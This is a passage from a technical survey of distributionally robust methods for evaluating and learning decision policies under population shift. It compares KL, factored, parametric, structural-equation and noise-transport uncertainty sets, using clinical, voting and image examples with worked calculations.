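On the grid, holding the noise fixed raised the bound by about 31 points at both settings. This gain is more than a third of the loss under the joint ball at $\alpha=0.8$, but only a tenth at $\alpha=0.4$, where most of the loss comes from the danger of the cliff.

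In the sepsis simulation, ROPE removed about 30% of the joint ball's loss, but its bound of −0.662 is still very low. Ignoring discounting and unfinished cases, this bound means that 83% of patients die, compared with 52% without a shift. The independence assumption probably explains part of this, because glucose can take its most harmful path after every treatment in every state. ROPE's estimates also varied widely over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.148. The test involved no change of policy, because the policy under evaluation had also produced the log. The published results for both environments compare how low the bounds are, but don't show whether the bounds hold in a shifted environment.

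### Separate limits for inputs and rewards

ROPE can't allow for a change in how people respond to an action. Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022), in *Factored DRO*, consider a campaign that wants to use data from past elections to raise turnout. The town may have more single-person households than before, and letters to voters may have become less effective. *Factored DRO* gives each kind of change its own KL radius, $r_X$ for the inputs and $r_Y$ for the rewards.

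The bound comes from using the KL dual twice. The inner calculation finds the worst expected reward for each input and action, and the outer one finds the worst mix of inputs given those rewards:

$$q(x,a)=\sup_{b\ge0}\left\{-b\log E\big[e^{-Y/b}\mid x,a\big]-b\,r_Y\right\},$$

$$\underline V(\pi)=\sup_{c\ge0}\left\{-c\log E\Big[e^{-\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,q(X,a)/c}\Big]-c\,r_X\right\}.$$

This set is also rectangular, since the reward distribution can be at its worst for every input and action at once. It is still smaller than a joint ball of radius $r_X+r_Y$. The KL divergence of a joint distribution is the divergence of the inputs plus the average divergence of the rewards given the inputs, so the joint ball contains every member of the factored set. It also contains distributions in which only the rewards or only the inputs shift, with a divergence of up to $r_X+r_Y$.

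Mu and colleagues' main argument for separate radii concerns rewards that are either 0 or 1. At any given radius, a joint ball's bound then depends only on the overall share of failures, so robust learning picks the policy with the fewest failures today, just as ordinary learning does. Suppose that one policy succeeds for 90% of mild and 50% of severe cases, and another for 80% and 70%. With 30% severe cases, their values are 0.78 and 0.77, so the first has the higher bound under a joint ball. If a limit on the input mix allowed up to half of the cases to be severe, the worst-case values would be 0.70 and 0.75, and the second policy would be chosen. Mu and colleagues point out that the voting study by Si, Blanchet and colleagues avoided this problem, because subtracting a different cost for each action made the reward non-binary.

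A shift in the input mix doesn't change the best action for each group, so the analyst has to choose between those two policies only if they can't be combined. Mu and colleagues therefore assume that the policy class is too simple to fit every input, which they consider typical of real problems. The input radius matters for evaluating a given policy even without this assumption.

With a finite number of inputs and actions, they estimate $q$ separately for each combination, and the error in the policy's bound shrinks at about $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. For continuous inputs, they predict the first five powers of the reward and use them in a series approximation to $E[e^{-Y/b}]$. This approximation is reliable only when $b$ is large compared with the rewards. At $Y=1$ and $b=0.2$, $e^{-Y/b}$ is 0.007, but the approximation gives about −12. Their main experiments avoid the problem by using a reward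 radius of 0.001, which keeps $b$ large. The approximation could fail if an analyst expects a substantial change in rewards.

Mu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated data, scene classification and voting in Michigan. After the inputs shifted, the factored method's policies did better than the joint ball's. In the simulation, the factored method did worse than ordinary learning when the population hardly changed, but increasingly better as the population moved further away. Its input radius was fixed in the simulation, while the joint ball was given the best radius for each test population. When only the rewards shifted, both methods performed well.

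*Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) replaces both KL balls with optimal-transport sets, so the analyst can allow more movement between clinically similar states than between very different ones. Earlier guarantees for factored sets required the log to contain every action for every input. Luong and colleagues subtract a margin of error from each estimated reward, and then need only the actions that the best robust policy would use. Every kind of input still has to appear in the log, because the target population might contain more of it. The gap between the learned policy's worst-case value and the best possible one shrinks at about $1/\sqrt n$, and is larger if the adversary can move people into groups that are rare in the log. They prove that, in general, no method can improve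 on this rate by more than a constant factor.

They tested the method on the International Stroke Trial, which randomised 19,435 patients to combinations of aspirin and heparin. They held out four countries with 2,002 patients and used the others to learn the policies and choose the radii. The policies could use only age and consciousness, with a limit on how often they assigned heparin. The estimated share of patients in the held-out countries who would be alive and independent after six months was 43.36% under the factored policy and 35.84% under a joint-KL policy. With both radii set to zero, their method reached 36.30%, so the robustness itself seems to have helped. The 90% interval for the gain over the joint-KL policy runs from 2.3 to 11.05 points, but it reflects variation between hospitals within these four countries, and the gain could be quite different in another country. The comparison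 measures the learned policies' performance and doesn't test their lower bounds.

Separate radii don't help much if they have to be very large. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, measured KL divergences of up to 2.25 between parts of a synthetic dataset. The true return was between 0 and 1, but the average estimate of the worst case was −86 for the joint ball and −35 for the factored set before they restricted the estimates to that range. An exact KL bound can't be lower than the lowest possible reward, so the numerical method must have failed as well. On voting data, where the largest divergence was 0.13, the estimates were 0.10 for the joint ball and 0.17 for the factored set.

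### When the target's inputs are known

Sometimes the analyst has no rewards from the target population but can see its inputs. If only the input mix differs, no worst case is needed, and the analyst multiplies each importance weight by the ratio of the input distributions:

$$V_{\text{target}}(\pi)=E_{\text{log}}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{target}}(X)}{P_{\text{source}}(X)}\,W\,Y\right].$$

If half of the clinic's future patients will have severe cases, this multiplies the weights of mild cases by 5/7 and those of severe cases by 5/3, and the estimate is 0.70.

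Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, derive the best precision any estimator can achieve in this setting in large samples, and their doubly robust estimator achieves it. Unlike the standard doubly robust estimator, theirs averages the reward model's predictions over the target's inputs and weights the model's errors by the product of two ratios, one between the policies' action probabilities and one between the input distributions. They estimate the second ratio without assuming a particular form for it.

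These products can become very large if the target has many people of a kind that is rare in the log. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by changing the reward model. Its predictions minimise the worst-case error in the target population over all reward distributions that roughly match certain averages in the log. Each prediction is a compromise between a fit to the log and a default value chosen in advance, and it is closer to the default when the combination of input and action is rarer in the log relative to the target.

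Guo and colleagues compared their estimators with standard ones in 1,260 settings. Theirs were more accurate in over 90% of the settings where only the policy changed and in over 72% of those where the inputs could also shift. Their worst case covers uncertainty about rewards given the logged data, but not changes in the rewards themselves. The result is a single estimate, not a lower bound, although an analyst who sets a low default reward will get cautious predictions where the log has little data.

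## Limiting how far a mechanism's parameters can move

A density-ratio cap or a KL radius limits the size of a shift but not its form. A factored KL set, for example, lets recovery fall sharply for one kind of patient and stay the same for all others, even if no medical cause would do that. Another approach describes a shift as a change in a few named parameters of a mechanism, such as the rate at which doctors order tests or the effect of cholesterol on heart attacks, and limits how far those parameters can move. A clinician who doesn't know what a KL radius of 0.1 means may still know roughly how many fewer tests the new hospital orders.

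### Shifting the log-odds

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, developed this idea for prediction models, but it carries over to policies. Take a variable $W$ with direct causes $Z$, and suppose that its mechanism has the form

$$P(w\mid z)=g(w)\exp\big(\eta(z)\,T(w)-h(\eta(z))\big).$$

Statisticians call this an exponential family and $\eta$ its natural parameter. The function $h$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $W$ is binary, $T(w)=w$ and $\eta$ is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $W$ is a count with a Poisson distribution, $\eta$ is the log of the average count. Since $\eta$ can depend on $z$ in any way, the form doesn't restrict binary or categorical variables, but it does restrict continuous ones.

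A shift replaces $\eta(z)$ with $\eta(z)+s(z;\delta)$ and leaves the other mechanisms as they were in the log. The analyst chooses the function $s$ and a limit on $\delta$. With $s=\delta$, the log-odds move by the same amount for everyone. With $s=\delta_0(1-z)+\delta_1z$, they can move by different amounts for the two values of a binary cause. The function can also depend on a variable that had no effect on $W$ in the log, as long as the arrow this adds to the graph doesn't create a cycle.

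The log-odds scale makes shifts in common and rare events more comparable. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.6 is a modest change, but adding it to a probability of 0.0001 makes the event a thousand times as common. Adding 1 to the log-odds instead raises the two probabilities to 0.80 and 0.00027. Experts can still describe a shift in a binary variable by its overall rate, for example by saying that testing might fall from 20% to 15%. Software can convert this to log-odds because each achievable overall rate corresponds to exactly one uniform shift $\delta$.

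In Thams and colleagues' laboratory example, half of the patients are sick. Doctors order a test for 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones, and sick patients tend to have higher results. A model predicts who is sick from the test result. It predicts that untested patients are healthy, since doctors mostly test the sick. Its predictions are correct for 75% of patients. In a new hospital, the log-odds of testing may move by $\delta_0$ for healthy patients and by $\delta_0+\delta_1$ for sick ones.

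| Limits on the shift | Worst case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All healthy patients get a test, and no sick ones do | 16% |
| $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | Nobody gets a test | 50% |
| $\delta_1=0$, $\delta_0$ between −1.05 and 1.05 | Testing falls from 50% of patients to 30% | 69% |

Thams and colleagues imagine these rows as rounds of a conversation in which the analyst shows doctors the worst case, the doctors object that no hospital would do that, and the analyst tightens the limits. A density-ratio cap is harder to adjust this way. If it applies to testing given disease, any cap above about 3.7 allows the reversal in the first row. The danger of setting limits through conversation is that doctors may reject plausible shifts just because they are unwelcome, and Thams and colleagues warn that a worst case over the wrong shifts can be misleadingly optimistic.

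### A quadratic approximation to the value

To find the worst $\delta$, Thams and colleagues approximate the expected reward near $\delta=0$. One could instead reweight the logged records by the density ratio between the shifted and logged distributions and search for the $\delta$ with the lowest weighted average reward, but the weights can become very large, and this average usually has several local minima as a function of $\delta$.

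For a uniform shift $s=\delta$, the density ratio is $\exp(\delta T(W)-h(\eta+\delta)+h(\eta))$. Its derivative at $\delta=0$ is $\epsilon=T(W)-E[T(W)\mid Z]$, and its second derivative is $\epsilon^2-E[\epsilon^2\mid Z]$. Multiplying each by the reward $Y$ and averaging gives the slope and curvature of the value, and both turn out to be covariances in the logged data:

$$g=E\big[\mathrm{cov}(Y,T(W)\mid Z)\big],\qquad H=E\big[\mathrm{cov}(Y,\epsilon^2\mid Z)\big],\qquad V(\delta)\approx V(0)+g\,\delta+\tfrac12H\delta^2.$$

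The analyst can estimate $g$ and $H$ without density ratios by predicting $Y$ and $T(W)$ from $Z$ and averaging products of the prediction errors. If several parameters shift, $g$ becomes a vector and $H$ a matrix.

The analyst then minimises the quadratic over all shifts with $\|\delta\|\le\lambda$. Because there is only one quadratic limit, this is the trust-region problem, which specialised solvers handle in polynomial time even though the quadratic may curve downwards in some directions, which often makes a problem intractable. A shift on the boundary is optimal if some $\mu\ge0$ satisfies $(H+\mu I)\delta=-g$ and $H+\mu I$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the search is mostly over $\mu$.

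A single limit on the length of $\delta$ also prevents all the parameters from taking their worst values at once. Suppose the clinic's severity log-odds may rise by up to 1 and the log-odds of recovery among treated severe cases may fall by up to 1. Separate limits form a rectangular set, so both shifts can happen in full together, and the value of treating everyone can fall to 0.56. If the limit of 1 applies to the combined length of the two shifts, the set is not rectangular and the lowest value is about 0.63.

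If only severity shifts, the slope is $0.21\times(0.5-0.9)=-0.084$ and the curvature is −0.0336. The approximation is then $0.78-0.084\delta-0.0168\delta^2$:

| Rise in severity log-odds | Severe share | Exact value | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 1 | 54% | 0.685 | 0.679 |
| 2 | 76% | 0.596 | 0.545 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.542 | 0.377 |

The last approximation is too low to be possible, because the value would be 0.5 even if every patient were severe. The severe share levels off as it approaches 100%, but the quadratic falls faster and faster.

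These errors are all in the cautious direction, but they can also go the other way. If 70% of the clinic's patients were already severe, the value would be 0.62 and the quadratic would turn upwards at $\delta=2.5$. Its lowest value over shifts of up to 5 would be 0.515, slightly above the true worst case of 0.501, so it wouldn't be a valid lower bound.

Thams and colleagues give a limit on the error for a uniform shift in one variable. The limit is half of $\|\delta\|^2$ times the largest change in curvature between 0 and $\delta$. In the clinic this is 0.021 at a shift of 1, so subtracting it from 0.679 gives a guaranteed value of 0.658. At a shift of 3 it is 0.32, which leaves a guarantee of only about 0.05. The limit also depends on covariances in the shifted populations, so the analyst needs reweighting to estimate it.

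For a single binary input like severity, the analyst can reweight the records for each candidate shift instead of using the approximation. In Thams and colleagues' simulation, reweighting stayed accurate for a binary testing variable while the quadratic approximation diverged from the true value. Reweighting does much worse with continuous variables. If the reward is a normal variable whose mean shifts by three standard deviations, their variance formulas imply that reweighting needs about 860 times as many records as the approximation for the same precision.

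The approximation is exact when all the equations are linear, the loss is squared prediction error, and the shift moves the mean of a variable without causes. Researchers had already used this case to train predictors that are robust to limited shifts. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) continues that work by bounding the second moment of an additive shift by a matrix, and considers cases where the training data don't determine the worst-case risk.

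### The face-image test

Thams and colleagues' larger test used a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces. They simulated attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick from a known causal graph and generated an image for each set of attributes. This let them generate images from any shifted population and measure the classifier's real accuracy there. The shift had 31 parameters, one for each attribute and combination of its causes.

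With a limit of $\lambda=2$, the shifts found with the quadratic lowered the average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. A search over reweighted records lowered it only to 88.9% and took 2.14 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the quadratic. The quadratic found the more damaging shift in 96 of 100 repetitions. In one typical repetition, its shift was more damaging than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. That shift raised the share of older women who are bald from 5% to 11% and lowered the share of young women wearing lipstick from 92% to 87%.

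The reweighting search also gave poor estimates of the damage. It predicted an accuracy of 82.1% under its own shift, almost seven points too low, probably because it picked shifts where a few large weights happened to fall on misclassified images. For larger limits, the comparison changes:

| Limit $\lambda$ | Accuracy under the quadratic's shift | Quadratic's estimate for that shift | Reweighted estimate for that shift | Accuracy under the reweighting search's shift |
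|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 74.6% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 60.1% | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 46.6% | 62.5% | 59.6% |

At $\lambda=10$, the quadratic overstates the damage by 18 points and misses shifts that are five points worse than the one it finds. Thams and colleagues got the most reliable estimates by using the quadratic to find a shift and reweighting to evaluate it. These estimates were off by only one to two points at every limit. This is a good way to find and measure a weakness, but it gives no guaranteed value because a worse shift may exist.

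### Using the approximation for a new policy

We can see the classifier's errors in the log, but not the rewards of a new policy. Avery and colleagues used the quadratic method as a baseline only for the random policy that had produced their data. They say they left it out of their tests of other policies because specifying a shift in the actions would require enumerating the whole transition function, which would take too much computation.

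This isn't necessary for evaluation. Thams and colleagues' method treats the loss as any random variable recorded in the log, so the analyst can use the reward multiplied by its importance weight. If the behaviour policy keeps its logged form in the calculation while other mechanisms shift, then

$$E_{\delta}\!\left[\frac{\pi(A\mid Z)}{\pi_b(A\mid Z)}\,Y\right]=V_\delta(\pi),$$

where the left side is an average over the shifted population under the old policy and the right side is the new policy's value there. The weights account for the change of policy, so $\delta$ only has to describe the change of population.

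In the clinic, the covariance between severity and the weighted reward is −0.084, which equals the earlier slope, and the curvature also matches. With 10,000 records, the analyst would know the slope to within about 0.007 at 95% confidence. The method also works for the reward mechanism. If the log-odds of recovery fall by 1 for all treated patients, the approximation gives 0.617 and the exact value is 0.618.

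The weights add variance, as they always do in off-policy evaluation, but no weight could have exceeded 9 in Avery and colleagues' voting data, which came from a randomised experiment that sent each kind of letter with probability 1/9 and no letter with probability 5/9. The decision makes more sense for policy learning, where every candidate policy has its own slope and curvature. Thams and colleagues leave open whether the resulting search for the best worst case is tractable.

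### Intervals around the coefficients

Avery and colleagues' own method uses structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an intercept and noise:

$$W=\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jZ_j+(\varepsilon+\mu)\,\sigma.$$

The parameters $\mu$ and $\sigma$ shift the mean and spread of the noise. An alternative is to constrain the noise distribution with a KL limit or a transport ball. If an action affects $W$ directly, each action has its own equation.

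The analyst fits the equations separately to data from several places, and each parameter's interval runs from its smallest fitted value to its largest. If a coefficient is 0.05 in one city and 0.1 in another, its interval is 0.05 to 0.1. The worst-case value is the lowest average reward for any choice of parameters within these intervals. The analyst can add other knowledge as a constraint. In one example, an analyst setting the security level of a computer system knows that breaches will be 25% more common than average.

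This set is rectangular, and it can include equations that resemble none of the fitted ones. Suppose an outcome follows $0.2+0.6x$ in one hospital and is always 0.5 in another. Both equations predict 0.5 at $x=0.5$. But the intervals also allow an equation with the lower intercept, 0.2, and the lower slope, 0, which predicts 0.2.

The optimisation is difficult because unknowns multiply each other. If diet affects cholesterol and cholesterol affects heart attacks, the effect of diet on heart attacks contains a product of two uncertain coefficients. Avery and colleagues replace each product $\beta z$ with a new variable $v$ and require

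$$l\,z\le v\le u\,z,$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the ends of the interval for $\beta$. This is linear in $v$ and $z$, so standard solvers can handle it, but it is correct only if $z$ is never negative. Avery and colleagues therefore rescale the data to run from 0 to 1 and require the shifted variables to be non-negative. A side effect is that, if age is one of these variables, the target population can't contain anyone younger than the youngest person in the data.

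The proof that the linear version is equivalent to the original problem holds for a single record but not in general. With many records, each needs its own $v$, and nothing forces the records to share a coefficient. Take two records with $z=0.1$ and $z=1$, an outcome of $0.5+\beta z$ that can't be negative, and $\beta$ between −1 and 1. A shared coefficient can't go below −0.5, so the average outcome is at least 0.225, whereas separate coefficients allow an average of 0.2. The bound from the linear version is therefore still valid but can be looser than necessary.

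Binary variables are a more serious problem because their equations describe log-odds, and the function that converts log-odds to probabilities is curved. Avery and colleagues approximate it with three straight lines. The middle one runs from a probability of 0.05 at log-odds of −3 to 0.95 at log-odds of 3, and it is off by up to about 0.09. In their worked example, log-odds of −2 become a probability of 0.2 instead of the correct 0.12.

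This error can make the bound too high. If the clinic's severity log-odds rise by 3, the straight line gives a severe share of 82% instead of 90%, so the worst-case value is 0.571 instead of 0.542. More line segments would reduce the error but make the program slower to solve.

### The synthetic and voting experiments

Avery and colleagues compared their method with joint and factored KL sets on synthetic data and on the Michigan voting data. The synthetic data came from linear equations with ten variables and three actions, and most coefficients could lie between −3 and 3. For the voting data, they simulated letter costs that differed between cities. They trained on some cities and tested on five others. The methods were given the test cities' inputs, but not their rewards.

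The structural-equation method had lower evaluation bias than both KL methods on both datasets. For the random policy, it also did better than the quadratic method on the synthetic data and about the same on the voting data. The quadratic method used continuous variables sorted into six bins, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Evaluation with the factored KL set took up to 23 hours, while the structural-equation and quadratic experiments each took less than one.

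These results depend on what counts as the true worst case. For the synthetic data, it was the lowest return among 1,000 sampled datasets. This is a good benchmark if only one number is uncertain, because some of the 1,000 draws will be very close to the worst end of its interval. It becomes too optimistic as more numbers vary. If the reward is a sum of ten independent quantities, each uniform over an interval, the lowest of 1,000 draws typically gets less than 60% of the way from the average to the true minimum. A method that finds the true minimum would then appear biased.

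For the voting data, the true worst case was the return in the worst city. This benchmark is realistic, but, as with ROPE's tests, a bound's closeness to it doesn't show that the bound would hold in a new city. The radii of the joint and factored KL sets were set from differences between the same kinds of datasets, so the comparison still suggests that the intervals used that information better.

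The synthetic data also suited the method, since they came from equations of the kind it assumes. Avery and colleagues tried nonlinear data as well. Their method evaluated policies about as accurately as before if only the equations for the other variables were nonlinear. It did worse if the reward was a sine function of its causes, though it still tended to beat the KL methods. (They ran separate tests with wrong graphs and overlooked variables.)

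The advantage was smaller for learning. On the synthetic data, their method learned policies that varied little from run to run, while the KL methods had trouble converging. Avery and colleagues report that such methods can stop at local extrema or fail to converge. But on the voting data, their policies were no better than those from the KL methods. One likely reason is that a change in the mix of voters doesn't change the best letter for each voter. The cities also differed much less than the synthetic datasets, which made the task easier for the KL methods.

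### Finding the worst population before the policy

Avery and colleagues first find the worst population, using the logged actions, and then evaluate or learn a policy. This is much simpler than searching over populations and policies together. They offer a proof that the policy doesn't affect which population is worst, assuming that the log contains every action for every kind of input, that all variables are non-negative, and that the worst shifts in different variables can occur together.

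The proof fails if an input raises the reward under one action and lowers it under another. Suppose a drug cures 80% of older patients and 40% of younger ones, and surgery cures 40% of older patients and 80% of younger ones. The share of older patients, $q$, can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. In the log, doctors gave the drug to 40% of patients regardless of age. All three assumptions hold in this example.

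| | Cure rate | Worst $q$ | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged choices | $0.64-0.08q$ | 0.7 | 0.584 |
| Drug for everyone | $0.4+0.4q$ | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Surgery for everyone | $0.8-0.4q$ | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Drug or surgery with equal probability | 0.6 | Any | 0.60 |

An analyst who first finds the worst population for the logged choices will fix $q$ at 0.7. Giving everyone the drug then appears to guarantee a cure rate of 0.68, the best of any rule that ignores age. Its actual worst-case cure rate is 0.52, which is lower than the 0.60 guaranteed by choosing at random.

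The proof's argument about inputs relies on the fact that the action doesn't appear in their equations, so treating patients doesn't change their ages. But the worst age mix depends on how age affects the reward, which in this example depends on the treatment. The same can happen in Avery and colleagues' synthetic data, because the line relating the inputs to the next variable has a different slope for each action.

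The argument works if each uncertain parameter shifts the expected reward in the same direction under every policy. For example, if higher cholesterol always causes more heart attacks and only the size of the effect is uncertain, the largest effect is the worst one whatever the hospital prescribes. A wrong age mix also doesn't worsen a learned policy that can use age freely. In general, though, the value reported for such a policy can be too high, because the population was the worst one for a different policy.

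For evaluation, the analyst can fix this by putting the target policy's actions into the program before minimising, but must then solve the program once for each policy. Learning a policy that can't use all the inputs is harder, because the analyst has to search for the policy and its worst-case population together.

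## Limiting changes in the noise

Avery and colleagues' structural equations let the mean and spread of each noise term vary within an interval. A more general approach lets the whole noise distribution change but keeps every function fixed. The new population then has the same causal laws and differs only in unrecorded factors. Suppose the log doesn't include diet, so salt intake is part of the noise in blood pressure. If people near another hospital eat more salt, their blood pressure rises, and strokes rise by as much as the function from blood pressure to strokes implies. A transport ball on the observed data would also allow blood pressure to rise with no effect on strokes.

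### A transport ball on the noise

Let $U$ be the vector of noise terms and $P_U$ its distribution in the source population. Let $g_\pi$ be the function that turns noise into observed variables when the target policy chooses the action, and let $r$ be the reward. The worst-case value is

$$\underline V(\pi)=\inf_{Q:\;W(Q,P_U)\le\rho}E_Q\big[r(g_\pi(U))\big],\qquad W(Q,P_U)=\min\sqrt{E\|U'-U\|^2},$$

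where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws $U$ from $P_U$ with draws $U'$ from $Q$. An adversary may move each person's noise, as long as the root-mean-square distance is at most $\rho$. (If the policy randomises, its own random draws stay outside the ball.)

To use this, the analyst needs the noise distribution, which the log doesn't contain. In an additive model, $X_i=f_i(pa_i)+U_i$, the analyst can estimate $f_i$ by regression and take the residuals as the noise. More generally, if $X_i$ always increases with its noise, a person's noise is their rank among people whose direct causes have the same values. Neither method works for the clinic's recovery variable, because when a treated mild patient recovers, we learn only that $U_Y$ was at most 0.9.

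Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, search for the worst population by adding a perturbation to each recovered noise sample. They choose the perturbations by gradient ascent on the loss, with a limit on their total squared size. They recover the noise exactly if they know the functions, and approximately if they have to estimate them. The same search would work for a policy's reward, but it could miss the worst case, as Jalaldoust and colleagues' neural search could.

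Felekis and colleagues learn linear maps that translate a detailed causal model into a simpler one, but they don't evaluate policies. They measure how far the translated predictions are from the simpler model's own. With heavily corrupted data on battery manufacturing, their robust map had an average error of 297, compared with 320 for a version without robustness. The standard deviations were around 150, so this is weak evidence. On coloured images of digits, the error was 215, compared with 471 for the best alternative. The corruption was random noise added directly to the observed variables, so a disturbance to one variable didn't carry over to its effects. This differs from the kind of shift that motivates the method.

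### Structural causal optimal transport

In *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) also require the noise terms to stay independent of one another. Their shift set contains every population that has the same structural equations as the source, independent noise, and a distance of at most $\rho$ from the source. They define the distance using only pairings that move each noise term separately from the others.

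Their theory assumes a cost that adds up over the noise terms. The restriction on pairings then makes no difference, because the cheapest pairing of two populations with independent noise already moves each term separately. With squared costs,

$$W(Q,P_U)^2=\sum_i W(Q_i,P_i)^2,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the distributions of the $i$th noise term. If each term is a single number, the analyst can compute each part by sorting two samples and pairing them in order.

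The restriction does matter for other costs, such as the straight-line distance between observed records, and it makes the problem non-convex. Ehyaei and colleagues instead allow every pairing but add a penalty for moving the noise terms jointly. The penalised objective is a difference of two convex functions. Their algorithm repeatedly replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation and solves the resulting convex problem by Sinkhorn's method. This method rescales a table of pairings until its totals match both populations. The relaxed distance never exceeds the exact one, so the relaxed shift set contains the exact set, and the worst case over it is still a valid bound.

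However, the algorithm only computes the distance between two given populations. It doesn't find the worst population, and the authors leave the dual form that would do this to future work.

Independent noise also reduces the data needed to shrink the radius that covers sampling error, because the analyst can estimate each noise distribution separately and multiply the estimates together. In a model with ten one-dimensional variables and an unsquared transport cost, halving that radius then takes about four times as much data, compared with about a thousand times as much for an ordinary transport ball.

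The experiment compares worst-case losses for fixed functions of two variables, age and education, and involves no policies or predictors. Education is a multiple of age plus noise. The alternative shift set keeps the causal graph but lets the equation change. For the squared difference between age and education, the worst-case loss under this set was 5.5% higher than under the set that limits changes in the noise at radius 0.1, and 29.6% higher at radius 0.4. For the sum of age and education, the gap was about 1% or less. Ehyaei and colleagues estimated these losses from 10,000 randomly generated distributions per set, which may not include the true worst case.

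### A two-variable example

Suppose $X_1=U_1$, $X_2=2X_1+U_2$, and the reward is $X_2$, which equals $2U_1+U_2$. If the adversary moves the noise by $(d_1,d_2)$, the reward changes by $2d_1+d_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward falls by at most $\sqrt{2^2+1^2}=\sqrt5$ times the length of the move, so the expected reward can fall by at most $\sqrt5\,\rho$. The adversary achieves this by lowering everyone's $U_1$ by $2\rho/\sqrt5$ and $U_2$ by $\rho/\sqrt5$. With a ball of the same radius on the observed variables, the adversary can only lower $X_2$ directly, so the expected reward falls by at most $\rho$.

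The comparison reverses if the reward is $X_2-2X_1$. This equals $U_2$, so shifts within a noise ball lower it by at most $\rho$. A ball on the observed variables allows shifts that raise $X_1$ and lower $X_2$ together, which the structural equations would make difficult.

| Reward | Largest loss, ball on the noise | Largest loss, ball on the observed variables |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ | $\sqrt5\,\rho\approx2.24\rho$ | $\rho$ |
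| $X_2-2X_1$ | $\rho$ | $\sqrt5\,\rho\approx2.24\rho$ |

So causal structure can loosen or tighten the bound. The noise ball lets the averages of $X_1$ and $X_2$ move anywhere within an ellipse that extends $2.41\rho$ in one direction and $0.41\rho$ in the other. The ball on the observed variables lets them move within a circle of the same area, with radius $\rho$. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that their structural set lies inside the ordinary transport ball when both sets use the same cost. The two balls in the table use different costs, because one measures movement in the noise and the other in the observed variables.

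The same calculation works for any linear model. If $X=MU$ and the reward is $\theta^\top X$, the largest loss is $\rho\,\|M^\top\theta\|$. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, prove a version of this rule for the losses of linear predictors. They study fairness, so changes to a sensitive attribute, such as gender, don't count toward the limit on the shift. The worst-case loss is then the average loss at each person's worst value of the attribute, plus a penalty proportional to $\|M^\top\theta\|$ computed without the sensitive components. In tests on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, fewer people would get a different prediction if replaced by a similar person, but the method was slightly less accurate than ordinary training.

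In the two-variable example, the worst case moves everyone's noise by the same amount, so the noise terms stay independent and requiring independence doesn't change the bound. The requirement changes the bound a lot when harm comes from two problems occurring together. Suppose the reward is $-U_1U_2$, where both terms are independent standard normal variables before the shift, and $\rho=0.1$. The expected reward can fall by only 0.005 if the noise must stay independent, but by about 0.14 if the adversary can also correlate the two terms. Requiring independence is therefore risky if the target population might have a new unrecorded cause that affects both terms.

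### Shifts in directions never seen before

Limits on additive shifts in linear models are closely related. The model in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* is

$$X=A+\eta,\qquad Y=\beta^\top X+\xi,$$

where $A$ is the shift and the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ have the same distribution in every population. They may be correlated because of a hidden cause. The analyst chooses a matrix $M_A$ and requires that $M_A-E[AA^\top]$ has no negative eigenvalues. For the two-variable example, $\rho^2I$ gives the same limits on the averages as a ball on the observed variables, and $\rho^2\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}$ gives the same limits as the noise ball.

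The paper evaluates predictors of the form $b^\top X$ by their squared error. The worst shift adds $(\beta-b)^\top M_A(\beta-b)$ to the error in the unshifted population, so the analyst needs to know $\beta$ in every direction that might shift. A hidden cause can distort an ordinary regression, so the analyst can learn $\beta$ from the data only in directions where the training populations differed.

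For the remaining directions, the paper assumes a limit on the length of $\beta$ and takes the worst coefficients that fit the training data. Suppose the training populations differed only in the first of two inputs, and its coefficient is known from the data to be 1. If the analyst assumes that $\beta$ has length at most $\sqrt2$, the second coefficient could be anything from −1 to 1. If the second input may shift with a mean square of up to 4, a predictor with coefficient $b_2$ on that input has an extra error of up to $4(1+|b_2|)^2$. This is 9 if $b_2=0.5$ and 4 if $b_2=0$. The paper proves that, once the unseen shifts are large enough, the best predictor ignores the directions in which they occur. Its worst-case error still grows with the size of the shift.

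For a fixed policy with expected reward $\beta^\top E[X]$, the analyst can't adjust the coefficients $\beta$. The expected reward can fall by up to $\sqrt{\beta^\top M_A\beta}$, and in this example the second input alone could lower it by 2. More records from the same populations wouldn't reduce this possible loss, but data from a population where the second input had shifted would.

In the main experiment, the methods predicted the activity of 28 genes, each from three other genes. The training data included cells in which researchers had switched off one of the three. When the test data came from the same intervention, two existing robust methods, anchor regression and DRIG, did best. Once the test data included cells with a different gene switched off, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the new predictor did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the share of these cells.

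### Causal transport without a causal graph

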